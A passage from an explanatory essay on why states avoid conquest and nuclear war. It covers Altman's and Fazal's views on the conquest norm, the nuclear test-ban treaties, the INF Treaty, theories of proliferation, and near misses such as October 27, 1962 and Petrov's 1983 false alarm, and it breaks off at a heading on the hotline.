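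These counts overlook smaller seizures. In a 2020 article, Dan Altman compiled a fuller list of attempted conquests and found that attempts to take part of a country remained much more common than earlier researchers had thought. Before 1945 a conqueror often started a war and then occupied a large area, whereas more recent ones tend to seize a small area quickly and hope that the owner will not fight for it. They increasingly choose places with few inhabitants and no garrison.

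Altman concludes that governments were avoiding war more than conquest. If they had come to think that taking land was wrong, small seizures should have declined along with large ones, but they did not. This pattern resembles the stability-instability paradox and also fits Mueller's account of the long peace.

Fazal gives more weight to the norm against conquest. She argues that the United States upheld it and that strong states adapted by replacing foreign governments instead of annexing their countries. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003 followed this pattern. Installing a friendly government gives an occupier much of what a conqueror wants without redrawing a border. But an occupier may also prefer this because governing a hostile population is expensive, regardless of the norm.

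### Russia's annexations

Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 and claimed four more Ukrainian regions in September 2022, though it fully controlled at most one of them, Luhansk. The following month the UN General Assembly condemned the new annexations by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Hardly any government has recognized them. Russia staged referendums and spoke of self-determination, which suggests it did not want to defend conquest openly.

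But China and India abstained, and both bought large amounts of Russian oil. Many governments that voted against Russia did not impose sanctions on it. A government gives up almost nothing by voting, so its vote is poor evidence of how much it would sacrifice to uphold the norm. Western governments spent a great deal on Ukraine's defense, but those in Europe also had reason to fear that Russia would threaten them next. The norm did not prevent the invasion, and it is hard to say how much of the response it produced.

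The states that won the Second World War had good reasons to support a ban on conquest, since such a ban favors countries that are satisfied with their borders. The United States could buy what it needed from other countries and did not want more land. The Soviet Union had already expanded westward in the 1940s, and in the Helsinki accords of 1975 it got Western governments to declare Europe's borders inviolable.

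Weaker states benefited too. In 1964 most African governments agreed to respect the borders they had inherited from colonial rule, though Somalia and Morocco, which wanted territory from their neighbors, objected. Almost every government on the continent had a border that someone could dispute, so they were in an assurance game, in which each was safer if all of them accepted the existing borders.

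Powerful states have also made exceptions when the norm against conquest was inconvenient. The United States acquiesced when Indonesia seized East Timor in 1975. President Trump recognized Israel's annexation of the Golan Heights in 2019 and Morocco's claim to Western Sahara in 2020. An American draft peace plan of November 2025 would have recognized Crimea and two other Ukrainian regions as Russian in practice. Even in the clearest enforcement of the norm, the countries that expelled Iraq from Kuwait in 1991 were also protecting their oil supplies. The American record fits a country that values the norm but usually values other interests more.

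### Turning the taboo into law

The UN Charter bans conquest, but no equally clear rule covers nuclear weapons. In 1996 the World Court advised that using them would "generally" be unlawful, but it could not decide whether use would be lawful for a state whose survival was at stake, the case that nuclear-armed governments cared about most.

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its members to make, possess or use nuclear weapons under any circumstances. In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt it, and it took effect in January 2021. By September 2026 it had 75 members, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it (Kawasaki 2026, *核兵器禁止条約の第1回再検討会議が開かれます*).

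None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. In 2017 the United States, Britain and France said that they did not intend ever to join. They argued that the ban ignored the dangers that made deterrence necessary, did nothing about North Korea, and was incompatible with a policy that had kept the peace in Europe and North Asia for over 70 years. Western critics add that campaigners can use the treaty to put pressure on democracies but not on Russia, China or North Korea. In 2018 all five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty denied that the ban could help to create law binding on countries outside it. Supporters hope it will make nuclear weapons less respectable even in countries that never sign.

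Members of the nuclear ban treaty held their first review conference in New York from November 30 to December 4, 2026, with South Africa presiding. Their declaration rejected "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence concepts, doctrines and policies" and called nuclear weapons a threat to every state's security, as *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reported. They also agreed to help communities harmed by nuclear testing but put off creating an international trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

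Agreement was easier than at the NPT conference in May because the countries with the most to give up were not members. Most states that joined the ban gave up little, since they had no nuclear weapons and did not depend on anyone else's. No NATO member has joined. Japan, the only country to have suffered a nuclear attack, relies on American protection and has not joined either. Membership therefore follows national self-interest fairly closely, even though supporters make a moral case for the treaty.

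## Public movements, scientists and individual leaders

Explanations based on national self-interest usually treat a government as a single actor with one interest. In the 1950s, however, senior American officials disagreed about where the national interest in nuclear testing lay. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and senior Pentagon officials thought the United States had to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, thought the tests were damaging the country's reputation. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," Eisenhower said in May 1954, as Burr and Montford (2003) recount in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*.

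Both sides in this dispute had the national interest in mind. When officials disagree about what that interest is, protesters, scientists or a single leader may decide which view wins.

### Fallout and the 1963 test ban

In the Bravo test at the end of February 1954, an American hydrogen bomb exploded in the Pacific with a force of 15 megatons, nearly twice what its designers had expected. It spread dangerous radioactive fallout over about 5,000 square miles. The crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, fell ill, and one man died. Between 1953 and 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain conducted 231 nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

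Parents worried most about strontium-90, a radioactive ingredient of fallout. It is chemically similar to calcium, so it passed from grass to cows to milk, and children's bodies built it into their bones and teeth. A committee of scientists and citizens in St. Louis began collecting baby teeth in 1958. CounterPunch's *The Legacy of the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2013) reports that the committee measured strontium-90 in 320,000 teeth and found that levels had risen about fiftyfold between 1950 and 1963. Levels had been close to zero before the tests, so the rise was good evidence that fallout was reaching children, but it did not show how many were harmed. A government study in 2001 tentatively concluded that fallout from the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States.

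Protests abroad influenced Washington, as did protests at home. An American diplomat interviewed by ADST (2016), an oral history project, recalled that demonstrations in 1958 were bigger in England than in the United States. Dulles warned that year that the United States could lose major allies such as Japan, Germany and Britain if it refused arms control. So even an official who thought fallout was harmless had a security reason to take the protests seriously.

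The Soviet Union announced in March 1958 that it was halting its tests. That autumn the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain all stopped testing and began to negotiate a complete ban. The pause lasted nearly three years, until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. In 1962 the nuclear powers held a record 178 tests, as Kimball and Boese (2003) note in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*.

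The talks stalled over underground explosions, which could be mistaken for earthquakes in instrument readings. The United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors, at first about 20 times a year and later 8 to 10. Khrushchev offered two or three visits. Part of the American case rested on a mistake by Air Force analysts, who had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes. Their work was so secret that nobody found the error for several years. Khrushchev wanted to keep inspectors out because, he later wrote, they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". Coe and Vaynman think this danger makes arms control rare.

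A ban that left out underground tests would need no inspectors, because instruments could detect the other tests from a distance. Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed one in September 1961, but Khrushchev refused. In October 1962 the Cuban missile crisis brought the superpowers close to war. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor and antinuclear campaigner, then carried messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev and helped write the June 1963 speech in which Kennedy announced new talks, according to PeaceVoice's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons-Free World*. A month earlier, 34 US senators had proposed a resolution in favor of a partial ban, according to an IAEA history. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban in July, and negotiators finished the treaty in ten days.

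Both governments also hoped to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Kennedy was most worried about China, and Khrushchev about West Germany. Kennedy told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to sound out Khrushchev about joint action against China's program, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

Public alarm explains the American side of the 1963 test ban treaty better than the Soviet side. Khrushchev faced no marches at home. Since 1961, however, he had gone through the Cuban missile crisis, and his quarrel with China had worsened. Harriman, the chief American negotiator, thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate the Chinese.

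The Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed on August 5, 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and underwater. To win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Kennedy promised an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. The superpowers went on developing new weapons, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. Kimball and Boese argue that public pressure for further agreements faded once the tests were out of sight.

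The partial test ban was a bargain between Americans who disagreed about the national interest. It gave the protesters much cleaner air and let the military keep testing underground. A government would have preferred a complete ban if its main concern had been proliferation, or no ban if its main concern had been superiority.

### The complete ban and the threat to resume testing

The United States conducted its last nuclear test in September 1992, just before Congress imposed a moratorium. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT), which bans all nuclear explosions, opened for signature in September 1996. Since then only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested nuclear weapons.

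The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) has 188 signatories, according to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), and 179 states have ratified it, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). It still has no legal force, because all 44 named countries with nuclear technology must ratify it first and nine have not. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, China has signed but not ratified it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

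The moratorium suits the United States, which conducted more than half of the world's 2,000 or so nuclear tests and so has the most data. Experts interviewed by Losey (2025) in *Experts* agreed that if the country resumed full tests, others would follow and could catch up. On October 30, 2025, President Trump nevertheless ordered the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. It was unclear whether he meant nuclear explosions or missile flights. Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out in *A Return to Nuclear Testing* that the Department of Energy, not the Pentagon, tests warheads. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions.

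In February 2026 the United States accused China of having secretly set off a very small nuclear explosion at Lop Nur, its old test site, in June 2020. The Arms Control Association, which campaigns for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, says the available seismic data are inconclusive. The treaty would allow its members to request a short-notice inspection of the site, but it is not in force, partly because neither the United States nor China has ratified it.

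In 1958 the physicist Edward Teller, an opponent of the test ban, argued that a country could hide an underground nuclear explosion by muffling it. On September 30, 2026, the NNSA, the agency that maintains American warheads, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve the detection of small nuclear tests (NNSA, 2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes the experiment, which imitated a nuclear explosion in a large cavity that weakens the shock reaching the surrounding rock. A week later, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was pressing China to agree to mutual visits. As of October 9, the United States had threatened to resume nuclear explosions but had not done so.

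### The missiles in Europe

In 1976 the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could hit any city in Western Europe but could not reach the American mainland. In December 1979 NATO decided to deploy 572 American missiles in Europe starting in 1983, while offering talks that might make them unnecessary. Most were cruise missiles, but 108 were Pershing IIs, which could hit targets in the western Soviet Union in about ten minutes. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the plan in cities such as Bonn and London.

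Randall Forsberg, a young American defense researcher, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, by the historian Lawrence Wittner, describes her nuclear freeze campaign. Nearly a million people joined a rally in New York on June 12, 1982. That fall, voters backed a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it. The referendums covered about a third of the American electorate. Polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor and 20 percent opposed. The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution, but the Senate did not. President Reagan, who opposed the freeze, easily won re-election in 1984.

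Reagan had made his own proposal in November 1981, the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its new missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all its missiles of similar range. Several officials later said they had designed the offer to be refused, so that the American missiles could go ahead. Wittner reports in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that one of them called it "a formula for stalemate". But Reagan also wanted an answer to the protesters. Richard Burt, a State Department official, told a peace campaigner that his colleagues had taken the idea from her movement's banners. The Soviet Union refused the offer, and its negotiators walked out when the American missiles began to arrive in November 1983.

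Mikhail Gorbachev became Soviet leader in March 1985. In October 1986 he and Reagan met in Reykjavik, Iceland, where they came close to agreeing to halve their strategic weapons and remove all intermediate-range missiles from Europe. They also discussed abolishing all nuclear weapons. The talks failed because Gorbachev insisted on confining research on Reagan's planned missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative, to the laboratory, and Reagan refused. Many American officers and European leaders were alarmed at how much Reagan was willing to give up.

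Gorbachev had insisted on a package that tied the missiles in Europe to limits on the U.S. missile shield. At a Politburo meeting on February 26, 1987, Andrei Gromyko suggested taking the SS-20s out of the package, though he admitted this would be "a step backwards", according to notes in the National Security Archive's *On Soviet-American Relations and Negotiations on Nuclear and Space Armaments*. Two days later Gorbachev publicly offered a separate agreement on the missiles in Europe. He also gave up the Oka (SS-23) missile. Savranskaya and Blanton's *The Nuclear Abolition Package of 1986 and the Soviet Road to INF* calls it one of the Soviet military's most advanced systems. Soviet officers complained that its range was only 400 kilometers, too short for the treaty to cover.

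Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty on December 8, 1987. It banned all land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. The treaty was the first to require the superpowers to destroy existing weapons, according to *Milestones*, a State Department history.

These unequal numbers make the Soviet sacrifice look larger than it was. Gorbachev gave up missiles that could not reach the American mainland, and in return the United States removed missiles that could hit the Soviet Union within minutes. But Reagan had offered much the same trade in 1981, so the military logic alone cannot explain why the Soviets accepted it six years later.

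### Protest, scientists or Soviet decline?

Wittner gives most of the credit to public pressure. Robert McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, told Wittner that the White House had seen the freeze campaign as a threat to its weapons budget and to the president's re-election. In April 1982, Reagan began saying that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", which Trump, Putin and Xi repeated in 2026. Gorbachev said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar movements, though he was speaking to an American newspaper and had good reason to flatter Western opinion.

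The protests affected what Reagan said and helped to produce the zero option. But they did not stop the deployment of American missiles, and the freeze campaign was already fading when Gorbachev took office. If the European protesters had kept the missiles out, the United States would have had much less to trade for the SS-20s. The INF Treaty may therefore have depended on the movement helping to produce the zero option but failing to block deployment.

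The political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives more weight to scientists, especially those who met through Pugwash, a series of conferences that began in 1957 and brought together researchers from both sides of the Cold War. American participants worked hard to persuade Soviet colleagues that missile defenses could speed up the arms race, an argument that later became part of the case for the ABM Treaty.

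Evangelista argues in *The paradox of state strength* (1995) that the structure of Soviet government affected how much influence scientists and campaigners had. In a highly centralized state, outsiders have few ways to reach the leadership, but a leader they persuade can change policy quickly. After 1989, campaigners could speak more freely but had less success getting their policies adopted. This is useful evidence for his theory because the scientists' ideas had not changed.

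The best example in Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* is nuclear testing. In July 1985 Gorbachev announced a halt to Soviet tests and kept to it for a year and a half while the United States continued testing. In 1986 he let a private American group place seismometers near the main Soviet test site, although Khrushchev had refused even a single inspection in 1963. Abrams (2001), a review of the book, accepts that the halt came at least partly from scientists and not from the Soviet defense and foreign ministries. The halt would be hard to explain as a simple military calculation, though Gorbachev also gained good publicity and saved money.

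The evidence on Pugwash has limits. In *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), Evangelista calls a 1972 report particularly valuable, but the head of the Soviet group wrote it to justify continued government support and so had reason to exaggerate what Pugwash had achieved. Governments also influenced the scientists. China controlled its delegation, and the State Department sometimes restricted what American participants could do.

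Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that economic decline was the main reason the Soviet Union retreated. By CIA estimates, the American economy had grown about one percentage point a year faster than the Soviet one in the decade before 1985. Defense took 15 to 20 percent of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. A week before the Reykjavik summit, Gorbachev told the Politburo that the Soviet Union would lose a new round of the arms race because "we are already at the limit of our capabilities". On this view, new ideas appealed to Soviet leaders largely because the old policy had become too expensive.

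This explains why even Gromyko was willing to make concessions, but it explains the timing less well. Brooks and Wohlforth themselves report that Gorbachev at first planned to increase military spending, and they date his radical turn to 1988, after the INF Treaty. The Soviet Union also saved little money by scrapping missiles it had already paid for. Leonid Brezhnev and his two successors had known about the decline too, but they mostly tried to continue the old policy at lower cost.

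The American negotiator Edward Rowny thought that six years of "firmness and patience" had begun to produce results at Reykjavik. That firmness did give the United States missiles to trade, but it had also led earlier Soviet leaders to walk out of the talks.

Economic decline probably made some Soviet retreat likely under any leader. Without Gorbachev, it might well have come later and on terms less favorable to the United States. Scientists gave him some of his proposals, and the peace movement helped put the zero option in front of him. The retreat served Soviet self-interest, but other Soviet leaders with similar information had judged that interest differently.

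### How the INF Treaty ended

In 2014 the Obama administration accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729, that the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned. Russia denied it. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined the treaty, was free to build hundreds of the kind of missiles the United States had given up. President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would leave the treaty, which ended on August 2, 2019. The United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile 16 days later. In November 2024 Russia fired a new intermediate-range missile, the Oreshnik, at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. The missile did not carry a nuclear warhead.

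No mass movement tried to save the INF Treaty, so its end fits Wittner's view that governments disarm under public pressure. But Russia's violation of the treaty and China's missiles had also made it less valuable to the United States.

### Ruling coalitions and leaders' ideas of the nation

If who holds power affects arms control, it may also affect which countries build nuclear weapons. The political scientists Etel Solingen and Jacques Hymans have developed theories of this kind, and their predictions differ from those of a security explanation.

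| Explanation | A government's nuclear policy should change when |
|---|---|
| Security | a foreign threat or an ally's protection changes |
| Solingen: ruling coalitions | leaders who depend on foreign trade and investment gain or lose power |
| Hymans: national identity | a leader with a different idea of the nation takes office |

Solingen argues in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders look after the groups that keep them in power. Exporters, banks and firms with foreign investors lose heavily from sanctions, so a government that relies on them has good reason to avoid a bomb program. Protected industries, state enterprises and the armed forces lose less and may gain from confrontation. Her theory can explain why Japan, South Korea and Taiwan stopped short of the bomb despite dangerous neighbors, while closed economies such as Iraq, Libya and North Korea pursued it.

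Some cases fit this theory only in part. Argentina and Brazil agreed to joint inspections under presidents who were opening their economies, but the two countries had begun nuclear cooperation under earlier presidents. Park Chung-hee started South Korea's program in the middle of an export boom, though dependence on trade later gave American threats more force. India tested weapons in 1998, seven years after it began to open its economy.

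In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans argues that most leaders do not want the bomb, even when they could build it. The exceptions are "oppositional nationalists", who see a foreign rival as deeply hostile and their own country as at least its equal. Fear makes them want the weapon, and pride makes them confident that they can build it and handle the consequences. To identify them, Hymans counted references to other countries and wider communities in speeches by leaders of France, Australia, Argentina and India.

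According to the theory, only nine states have nuclear weapons because few leaders combine such fear and pride. The theory also fits some sudden changes of policy. John Gorton, Australia's prime minister from 1968 to 1971, distrusted the NPT and backed a reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. His successor shelved the reactor, and the next government ratified the treaty within weeks of taking office. West Germany signed the NPT soon after Willy Brandt replaced Kurt Kiesinger, although the Soviet threat was much the same.

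Security can still affect which leaders come to power, because voters may prefer a fearful nationalist when they feel threatened. India also supports Hymans's theory less than it first appears to. Atal Bihari Vajpayee, a Hindu nationalist, became prime minister in March 1998 and tested nuclear weapons less than two months later, as Hymans would predict. But Rajiv Gandhi, whom Hymans would not expect to want a bomb, had secretly approved work on usable weapons in the late 1980s. P. V. Narasimha Rao then prepared a test in 1995 but held back after American satellites detected the preparations. By the time Vajpayee ordered the 1998 tests, his predecessors had already put most of what he needed in place.

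## False alarms, near misses and luck

Self-interest can stop a leader from choosing nuclear war, but a war could also begin because a leader believes something false or someone acts without orders. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) argues that deterrence makes a rational decision to start a nuclear war hard to imagine. He says the remaining dangers include accidents, unauthorized use, wrong information and misjudgment during a crisis.

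Even a perfectly rational leader could start a war by mistake. Suppose a warning system reports incoming missiles. The leader rates the harm from waiting during a real attack at 20, because the attack will destroy missiles that the country could have fired, and the harm from launching on a false alarm at 100, because it starts a nuclear war that nobody wanted. Launching is then the better choice if the leader is more than about 83 percent sure that the attack is real.

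The leader's confidence in an alarm should depend on how likely an attack seemed beforehand. Suppose the system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm one night in a thousand. On a quiet night, when the chance of an attack is one in 10,000, an alarm raises it to only about 9 percent. In a crisis, when the chance is one in 100, the same alarm raises it to about 91 percent and the leader launches, so a fault that is normally harmless could start a war.

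### The Cuban missile crisis

In the summer of 1962 the Soviet Union began secretly shipping nuclear missiles to Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. Khrushchev wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to make up for Soviet weakness in long-range missiles. An American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites on October 14, and President Kennedy learned of them two days later. His military chiefs wanted to bomb the sites, but he chose a naval blockade and announced it on television on October 22.

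Kennedy feared that an attack on Cuba would kill Soviet troops and that Khrushchev would strike back in Europe. Bunn reports that Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at one in three. Kennedy also worried about incidents at sea. Unredacted's *The Cuban Missile Crisis* (2010) quotes his brother Robert's account that Kennedy's hand went to his mouth when he heard that the navy was using depth charges to signal to Soviet submarines.

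Khrushchev feared an invasion of Cuba, and on October 26 he offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade. Castro wrote to him that an attack was coming and that, if it did, the Soviet Union should fire its missiles. "We were completely aghast," Khrushchev told the Czechoslovak leader four days later, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022). He said twice in that meeting that the two countries had been on the verge of war.

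### October 27, 1962

On the morning of October 27, Khrushchev publicly added a demand that the United States remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. Around noon Washington time, a U-2 collecting air samples near the North Pole strayed into Soviet airspace because the northern lights kept its pilot, Charles Maultsby, from navigating by the stars. Soviet fighters tried to intercept him, and the American fighters sent to escort him home carried nuclear missiles. The National Security Archive (2008) found that Defense Secretary McNamara learned of the flight only at 1:41 p.m., more than an hour and a half after Maultsby had crossed the border. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that the Soviet Union could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber, "which might push us to a fateful step".

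The same day, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 and killed its pilot, Rudolph Anderson. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Black Saturday* recounts that they could not find their commanding general and had no time to ask Moscow, so they fired against Khrushchev's orders. General Maxwell Taylor recommended bombing the launch site the next day, but Kennedy put off a decision. The Americans planning an invasion did not know that Soviet forces had brought nearly 100 short-range nuclear weapons to Cuba.

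The Americans also did not know that the Soviet submarine B-59, which they were hunting in the Atlantic, carried a nuclear torpedo. The best-known account comes from Vadim Orlov, an officer aboard, quoted in *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (Mozgovoi, 2002). As the Americans dropped explosive signals around the submarine, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, shouted, "We will die, but we will sink them all". He then calmed down, consulted two officers and surfaced. Later retellings turned the consultation into a vote in which one of the two, Vasily Arkhipov, refused consent. The director of the National Security Archive told reporters in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*.

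In other accounts, the dangerous moment came after B-59 had surfaced to charge its batteries. In a 1997 talk translated by the National Security Archive, Arkhipov said that American planes flew 20 to 30 meters above the conning tower, shone searchlights and fired more than 300 shells. Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another submarine in the group, said that Savitsky thought war had begun and gave orders to dive and prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signaling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were only signaling, and called Savitsky back before the order reached the torpedo crew.

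Ketov was not aboard B-59. Arkhipov never publicly described an order to prepare the torpedo or his own part in stopping it. The submarine commanders left the incident out of the report they drafted that December, and the relevant Russian records are still secret. A captain with a nuclear torpedo probably believed, briefly, that he was under attack. Nobody knows whether he would have fired, or what Kennedy would have done if a nuclear explosion had sunk American ships.

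### The secret missile trade

On the evening of October 27, Robert Kennedy met the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin. In Dobrynin's cable to Moscow, which the National Security Archive has published, Kennedy warned that if American planes began returning fire over Cuba, "a chain reaction will quickly start that will be very hard to stop". He offered a public promise not to invade Cuba and said the president was also ready to remove the Jupiter missiles from Turkey within four or five months if Moscow kept this secret. Khrushchev announced the next day that he would withdraw his missiles from Cuba. The US Air Force began dismantling the Jupiters in April 1963 (Burr and Nuti, 2023, *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*).

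President Kennedy told his predecessor Harry Truman that he had rejected the trade. Theodore Sorensen, who edited Robert Kennedy's 1969 memoir, admitted in 1989 that he had cut an explicit reference to the trade. Most American officials therefore drew their lessons from the crisis without knowing about the trade. Two weeks after the crisis, a Pentagon study called it "a controlled conflict" and concluded that the threat of force had made the Soviet Union back down.

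Both leaders thought a compromise was better for their countries than war, so national self-interest explains the deal well. But they needed time to reach it, and on October 27 a pilot, a few air defense officers and a submarine captain could each have triggered a war first.

### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on September 26, 1983, a new satellite system alerted officers in a bunker south of Moscow that the United States had launched a missile. It soon reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reasoned that nobody would start a war with only five missiles and told his superiors that the alarm was false. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) suggests that the satellite had detected sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile field in Montana. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, clouds and satellite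 could line up to produce such a reflection. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle, so that one reflection could not cause a false alarm on both.

This explanation is an informed guess, and much of the story comes from Petrov himself. He could not launch anything, and at least three higher levels of command would have assessed the alarm, which weakens the popular claim that he prevented a nuclear war. Soviet forces mainly planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. A confirmed warning would probably have led to a preliminary order enabling retaliation, with no missiles launched until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil.

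Petrov's judgment still mattered. Soviet fighters had shot down a Korean airliner on September 1, and relations with Washington were very poor. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, frightened leaders would have had only minutes to work out that he was wrong.

### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On January 25, 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a large rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Norway had told Russia in advance, but the message did not reach the Russian radar crews, who saw what looked like a missile from an American submarine. President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time and had followed the rocket's path with his generals. Peter Pry, a former CIA officer, later called the incident "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age".

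Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) compares such claims with Russian accounts, many of which are much calmer. Officers at the warning station quickly saw that the rocket was heading toward Spitsbergen, in the Arctic, and the alert reportedly never reached the missile crews. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces and a coauthor of the study of Petrov's alarm, doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin that day either. He finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day, and he rates the danger at 3 out of 10.

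Yeltsin had reason to exaggerate, because the war in Chechnya was making his armed forces look weak. The services that ran the warning system also wanted to look useful, because a rival service was trying to take it over. In 1962 the incentives had favoured secrecy, and the Soviet navy hid the B-59 incident while the United States hushed up Maultsby's flight. The list of known near misses is therefore a poor guide to how many there were and how serious they were.

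### Why accidents are to be expected

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in 1984 that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents however careful their operators are. Their parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and they are "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Nuclear forces on alert are tightly coupled, as are chemical plants.

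In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan compared Perrow's theory with a more hopeful one, in which organizations can run dangerous technology very reliably if they put safety first, train constantly, add backups and learn from mistakes. He found a long series of near accidents in the American nuclear arsenal, which had looked like a good example of the hopeful theory because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion.

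On October 25, 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and raised the sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm, and pilots ran to nuclear-armed fighters thinking that war had begun. An officer drove onto the runway to stop them. Three days later, radar operators in New Jersey reported a missile from Cuba heading for Florida. They were running a test tape simulating such an attack when a satellite came over the horizon.

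Backups can also create new dangers. In January 1968 a B-52 with four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American warning radar at Thule, Greenland. If the base went silent, the bomber's crew was supposed to report whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If one of the bombs had exploded and destroyed the base, headquarters would have seen the same signs it expected from a Soviet attack.

Backups also help less when they can fail together. If each of two independent warning systems gives a false alarm one night in a thousand, both will do so on the same night about once in a million nights. If a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a computer they share, that rises to about once in 10,000 nights.

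Sagan argues that organizations learn poorly from such failures because their members want to avoid blame. Petrov's experience fits this argument. He believed that investigators tried to make him a scapegoat because they did not want to admit that the military had put a flawed system into service too early. An official could benefit from hiding the fault even though finding it was in the country's interest.

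However, Perrow's theory is hard to refute. It predicts that a serious accident will happen eventually, but not how soon, so 81 years without an accidental nuclear war are compatible with it. Sagan's near accidents can also be read another way, since in each of them something stopped the error before it led to war.

### Luck or good safeguards?

McNamara said that the world avoided war in 1962 because "we lucked out, absolutely lucked out, on both sides" (quoted in Hatfield, *Luck in war*). The political scientist Benoît Pelopidas thinks scholars should take such statements seriously. In *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), he points out that political and military leaders have long acknowledged nuclear luck, while scholars have mostly failed to account for it. If the peaceful end of a crisis depended on luck, it does not show that anyone was in control.

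B-59 is a good example of luck. Arkhipov was chief of staff of a group of four submarines and happened to be traveling on that one. If Ketov is right, Arkhipov also had time to act only because a man with signaling equipment was blocking the way.

According to the opposing view, which Weiner (2023) describes and criticizes, deterrence tends to "fail safe", meaning that when something goes wrong, technical safeguards work, calmer people prevail and leaders choose not to launch. American false alarms support this view. In November 1979 a training exercise appeared on live warning screens as a large Soviet attack, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip produced false counts of incoming missiles. Crews started bomber engines, but officers checked the warnings against satellites and radars, which showed nothing. The defense secretary told President Carter to expect more false alerts but said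 that "human safeguards" would prevent a crisis, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

Self-interest is part of why such safeguards work. An officer or president who knows that a mistaken launch would destroy the country has a strong reason to doubt an alarm. In the earlier example, if the harm from a mistaken launch were 1,000 instead of 100, a leader would have to be 98 percent sure before launching.

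But the alarms of 1979 and 1980 came when hardly anyone expected an attack. October 27, 1962, was a much harder test, and it fits Pelopidas's account better. Kennedy deliberately chose caution after Anderson's death, and that helped keep the peace. But his caution could not have stopped Savitsky, because Kennedy did not know that B-59 had a nuclear weapon.

### The hotline and other precautions

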